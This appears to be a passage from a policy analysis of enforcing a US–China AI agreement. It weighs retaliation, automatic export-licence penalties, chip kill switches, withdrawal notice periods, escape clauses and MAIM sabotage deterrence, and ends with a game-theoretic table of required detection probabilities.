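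Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, attributes much of the durability of trade agreements to the threat of retaliation in kind. A government that raises tariffs unlawfully knows that its partners can raise theirs. He considers investment treaties more fragile because only one side can make that threat. If a developing country seizes a foreign company's property, the company's home state can rarely do the same, since its own constitution or laws forbid it.

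If the United States and China matched each other's violations of an AI cap, they would bring back the race that the cap was meant to prevent. If China released a model without testing it, releasing an untested American model in response would put Americans in more danger. Washington would do better to suspend something that China values and that does not protect both countries, such as technical assistance or access to chips. The two governments should keep the incident channel open whatever else they suspend, because they would need it most during a dispute.

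A false alarm could also start a spiral of suspensions, with each government presenting its own as a reply to the other's. Limits on the size and length of any suspension would slow the spiral but also weaken the threat.

### Automatic penalties

An automatic penalty, such as snapback in the Iran deal, takes effect unless somebody stops it, although governments still have to enforce it.

A bilateral agreement could tie export licences to compliance. Washington could issue licences for AI chips that lapse every six months unless it certifies that China is complying, and Beijing could do the same with licences for minerals that American manufacturers need. Either government could then punish a violation by letting the licences expire, which is easier than building support for new sanctions. However, the more Washington restricts chip sales in ordinary times, the less it can threaten to withdraw.

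The trigger for penalties is the hardest part to design. In the draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The treaty's council can then demand more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. But the United States or China could probably block any of these steps, just as either could block an inspection. A trigger that both sides can observe directly would need no vote. For instance, the penalty could begin when a government refuses to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

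A trigger based on refused inspections would miss violations at sites that inspectors never ask to see. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could also provoke a refusal, perhaps by demanding entry to a military base unrelated to AI. If the penalty follows only half of the violations that inspectors find, inspectors have to find twice as many to deter cheating equally well.

### Assets and access at risk

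A state can make its promise more believable by first putting something valuable under its partner's control. If the state then violates the agreement, the partner only has to keep the asset or switch it off, so the threat is easier to believe than a sanction that harms both sides.

Scher and colleagues list three such arrangements but left them out of their main draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large chip clusters that would permanently shut the clusters down. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their approval. Or states could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner left the agreement.

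A forfeited asset enters the compliance condition in the same way as F, the reputation loss. For a training cap with T = 25, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the asset must be worth at least 29 to its owner if inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating. That is more than the value of keeping the cap instead of racing from the next period onwards, which is 20. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting cheating, an asset worth about 7 is enough.

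These arrangements also tempt whoever holds the asset to misuse it. In a crisis over Taiwan, either government might use the switches to disable the other's data centres, even if no one had broken the AI agreement, and a hacker who gained control of them could too. A host country might side with one power. The switches also wouldn't affect chips that a government had never declared. Expiring approvals for newly made chips would address more of the problem, but only if both governments trusted the design and neither had a large stock of older chips.

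### Notice before exit

States leave treaties more often than lawyers used to think, but most treaties never lose a member. Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, but only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 (3.5 per cent) had lost any members. The rate was 14 per cent for treaties concluded in the first five years of that period, perhaps because old treaties become outdated, which could happen much faster with rules for AI.

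In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) reports that 70 per cent of agreements in the wider version of her research have a withdrawal clause. Arms control treaties commonly let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The departing state judges this for itself, so the wording does little to stop it from leaving, and the notice period is the main restraint.

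If a government must keep complying, under inspection, until a notice period ends, it can't use withdrawal to get the payoff from cheating while the other side complies (T). Both sides move from the payoff when both comply (R) to the payoff when neither does (P). A state that gains from the agreement then has no reason to leave unless its interests or its leaders change. The 12-month notice period in Scher and colleagues' draft is far longer than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and about as long as a follower needs to catch up in Gan's model of an AI pause.

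Helfer points out that an easy exit encourages states to sign and to accept deeper commitments, but also lets them leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient and makes their partners reluctant to invest in the agreement. Some evidence suggests that requiring long notice of withdrawal doesn't deter states from signing. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods. This could be because a long notice period also restrains a state's partners. But few of the agreements had long notice periods, and the study did not cover security treaties.

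Some duties can also continue after exit. The US model investment treaty protects existing investments for ten years after the treaty ends, so a government can't attract foreign companies, leave, and then lawfully seize their property. An AI agreement could keep inspectors in declared data centres for a year after a member leaves, to look for a training run prepared during the notice period.

No clause can force a determined government to wait out a notice period. North Korea expelled international inspectors within weeks of the collapse of the Agreed Framework. But a state that breaks the notice rule gives its rivals a clear warning, which a secret violation would not.

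### Escape clauses for emergencies

An escape clause lets a state suspend a duty for a time without leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why trade agreements usually have one. Governments can't foresee how strongly their own industries will demand protection in a bad year, and a government under heavy pressure may break the whole agreement to get temporary relief. An escape clause lets it accept a known penalty instead, keep its reputation and return to compliance. Its partners tolerate this because they may need the same relief later.

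The price of openly suspending the duty must be high enough that a state won't pay it in ordinary years, but low enough that it will pay in an emergency rather than cheat. Suppose a state would gain 2 from cheating in an ordinary year and 12 in an emergency, and inspectors have an even chance of catching it. With R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the expected loss from cheating is 9, so the state complies in ordinary years but cheats in emergencies. If it can suspend the duty openly for a price of 5, it nets 7 in an emergency, compared with 3 from cheating, and still complies in ordinary years. At a price of 1, it would suspend the duty every year. At 10, it would cheat in emergencies. Any price between 2 and 9 works in this example, leaving aside the effect of later emergencies.

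Only 19 per cent of the agreements in Koremenos's sample have escape clauses, and Rosendorff and Milner note that the American–Soviet SALT agreements on nuclear arms had none. One likely reason is that a government can remove a tariff after an emergency, but weapons built during a temporary exemption from an arms limit can remain after the exemption ends.

A training cap has the same problem, because a state that trained a stronger model in an emergency could keep a copy. An escape clause would fit a testing rule better. If hackers were exploiting a serious software flaw, a government might let a company release a model that could repair the flaw, even though the model's tests were unfinished. The agreement could then require a full test within 30 days, with foreign experts present. The government invoking the clause would have to declare the emergency publicly, and the other government would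 have to accept the delay without retaliating. The clause would fail if officials began to treat every product launch as an emergency.

### Laws that outlast a government

Domestic law can partly protect an agreement from the next leader. In the nineteenth century, Americans assumed that a president needed Congress's authorisation to leave a treaty, but Nzelibe reports that the usual assumption now is that presidents can do so alone. He cites a proposal for the Senate to approve a treaty on condition that the president leave it only for specified reasons. American courts have tended to avoid such disputes, so the condition might be hard to enforce.

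Ordinary legislation would be more durable. If Congress required companies to test models and report incidents, a president who left the agreement could not repeal those duties alone. A future administration could still underfund the responsible agency or stop enforcing the law. Congress would also want an exception in case China cheated, and a president who wanted to leave the agreement could abuse it. A Chinese statute would reassure Washington less, because the Communist Party's leadership controls both the legislature and the courts.

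Political support may matter as much as legal form. Nzelibe argues that treaties that pass without opposition are the most fragile, because no organised group has a strong interest in defending them. Trade agreements were bitterly contested, and the exporters who had fought for them later protected them. However, he compares a few kinds of treaty that also differ in many other ways. His main example of resilience, the World Trade Organization, has also weakened since he wrote, because American vetoes on new judges left it unable to hear appeals from the end of 2019. Still, an AI agreement would probably be more durable if some companies made money from it, for example by selling verification equipment or certified models.

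### Threatened sabotage outside a treaty

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of promises. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would threaten to disable any rival AI project that seemed likely to endanger their survival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such measures could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

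The case for MAIM is that a rival building superintelligence may come to dominate everyone else, or may lose control of it and make everyone suffer. Either prospect gives other states a reason to intervene, even without a treaty. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by Oscar Delaney, sets out the argument in three steps. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, so it would sabotage the American project, and the United States would back down to avoid a world war. This kind of deterrence requires no trust, and the threat of sabotage alone might be enough. Sabotage could also stop a breakout before it succeeded, which a penalty imposed afterwards cannot do.

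Critics doubt that the threat would be clear enough. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because a government knows when it is under nuclear attack. AI models improve gradually, and no single training run may look decisive. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, which published the draft superintelligence treaty, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond. It concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet them.

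Another objection is that the United States and China are only months apart, so neither could gain a decisive lead. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that fully automated AI research could turn a short lead into a very large one. It also argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival did this, so governments will face threats of sabotage anyway and should try to make them stable. Some ways to do this, listed in the Center for AI Safety's summary, *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, are agreed rules for escalation, more openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres built far from cities.

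The reply about automated research is reasonable, but a faster takeoff also leaves less time to notice and respond. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival's project succeeded, and that either a cyberattack or a missile strike would stop it. If the state would lose 2 by launching a cyberattack, Barrett's test implies that the attack is worthwhile once the project has more than a 2 per cent chance of success. If it would lose 40 by launching a missile strike, because the strike could start a nuclear war, the chance has to exceed 40 per cent. The threat of a cyberattack is therefore believable early on, but real cyberattacks may only delay a project, and the threat of a missile strike becomes believable only later, perhaps too late.

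Sabotage can also make verification harder. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, inspectors lost track of the country's most highly enriched uranium. A government that expects attacks on its data centres also has a reason to hide them, and would see more danger in signing a treaty that reveals their locations.

Scher and colleagues try to combine the two approaches by writing the threat into their treaty. Its numerical limits on training set a clearer red line than MAIM does. An attacker would also have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. These rules would reduce misunderstandings, but they would not make it much easier to believe that one nuclear power would bomb another's data centres.

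### A worked package

The compliance condition can show which parts of an AI agreement need penalties most. A package might contain incident notices, testing before release and a cap on training compute. For each part, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9. The temptation T is 3.5 for incident notices, 6 for testing and 25 for the cap. It is low for incident notices because a state gains little by staying silent. These payoffs are invented, so the comparison between the parts matters more than any single figure.

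To deter cheating, incident notices need a detection probability of only about 0.03, and testing needs 0.17. The cap would need 1.22, so even perfect inspection would not deter cheating on it. If a cheater caught breaking the cap also faced lasting penalties, such as the loss of chip supplies, that lowered its payoff from P = 1 to −3 a year, the required probability would fall to 0.41.

The table varies one assumption at a time. In the last column, a state that escapes detection in the first period has broken out and receives T in every later period.

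| Part of the package | Original figures | Leaders care less about the future (δ = 0.8) | The gain from cheating (T − R) doubles | Undetected cheating leads to breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Testing before release | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Training cap, no added penalty | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Training cap, with penalty | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

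Incident notices stay easy to enforce throughout, and breakout is hardly a realistic danger for them. The cap is far more sensitive. Its required detection probability of 0.41 also assumes that the penalty lasts forever, which the punishing state may not want. If the penalty ends after three years and both sides then keep racing, the required probability rises to 0.79. If the agreement resumes then instead, even certain detection is not enough to make cheating unprofitable.

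Governments could try to get the same effect without a separate penalty by agreeing that a breach of the cap would end the whole package. If notices and testing were each worth as much as the cap, cheating on the cap would put 6 a year at risk instead of 2, and the requirement would again be 0.41. But the government that ended the package would lose its own warnings of AI accidents just as the race restarted, so a government considering cheating might not believe the threat.

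The risk of breakout is the biggest weakness in the case for a penalised cap. In the earlier example of random inspections, monthly visits had a 45 per cent chance of exposing a three-month training run. That would be just enough to deter cheating under the original figures, but deterrence would require an 87 per cent chance if undetected cheating led to breakout, and 93 per cent if a successful breakout was worth 50 a year instead of 25.

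Detection after a breakout comes too late to count towards these totals. If inspectors eventually found 95 per cent of secret runs, but found a third of those only after the run had succeeded, they would catch about 63 per cent in time.
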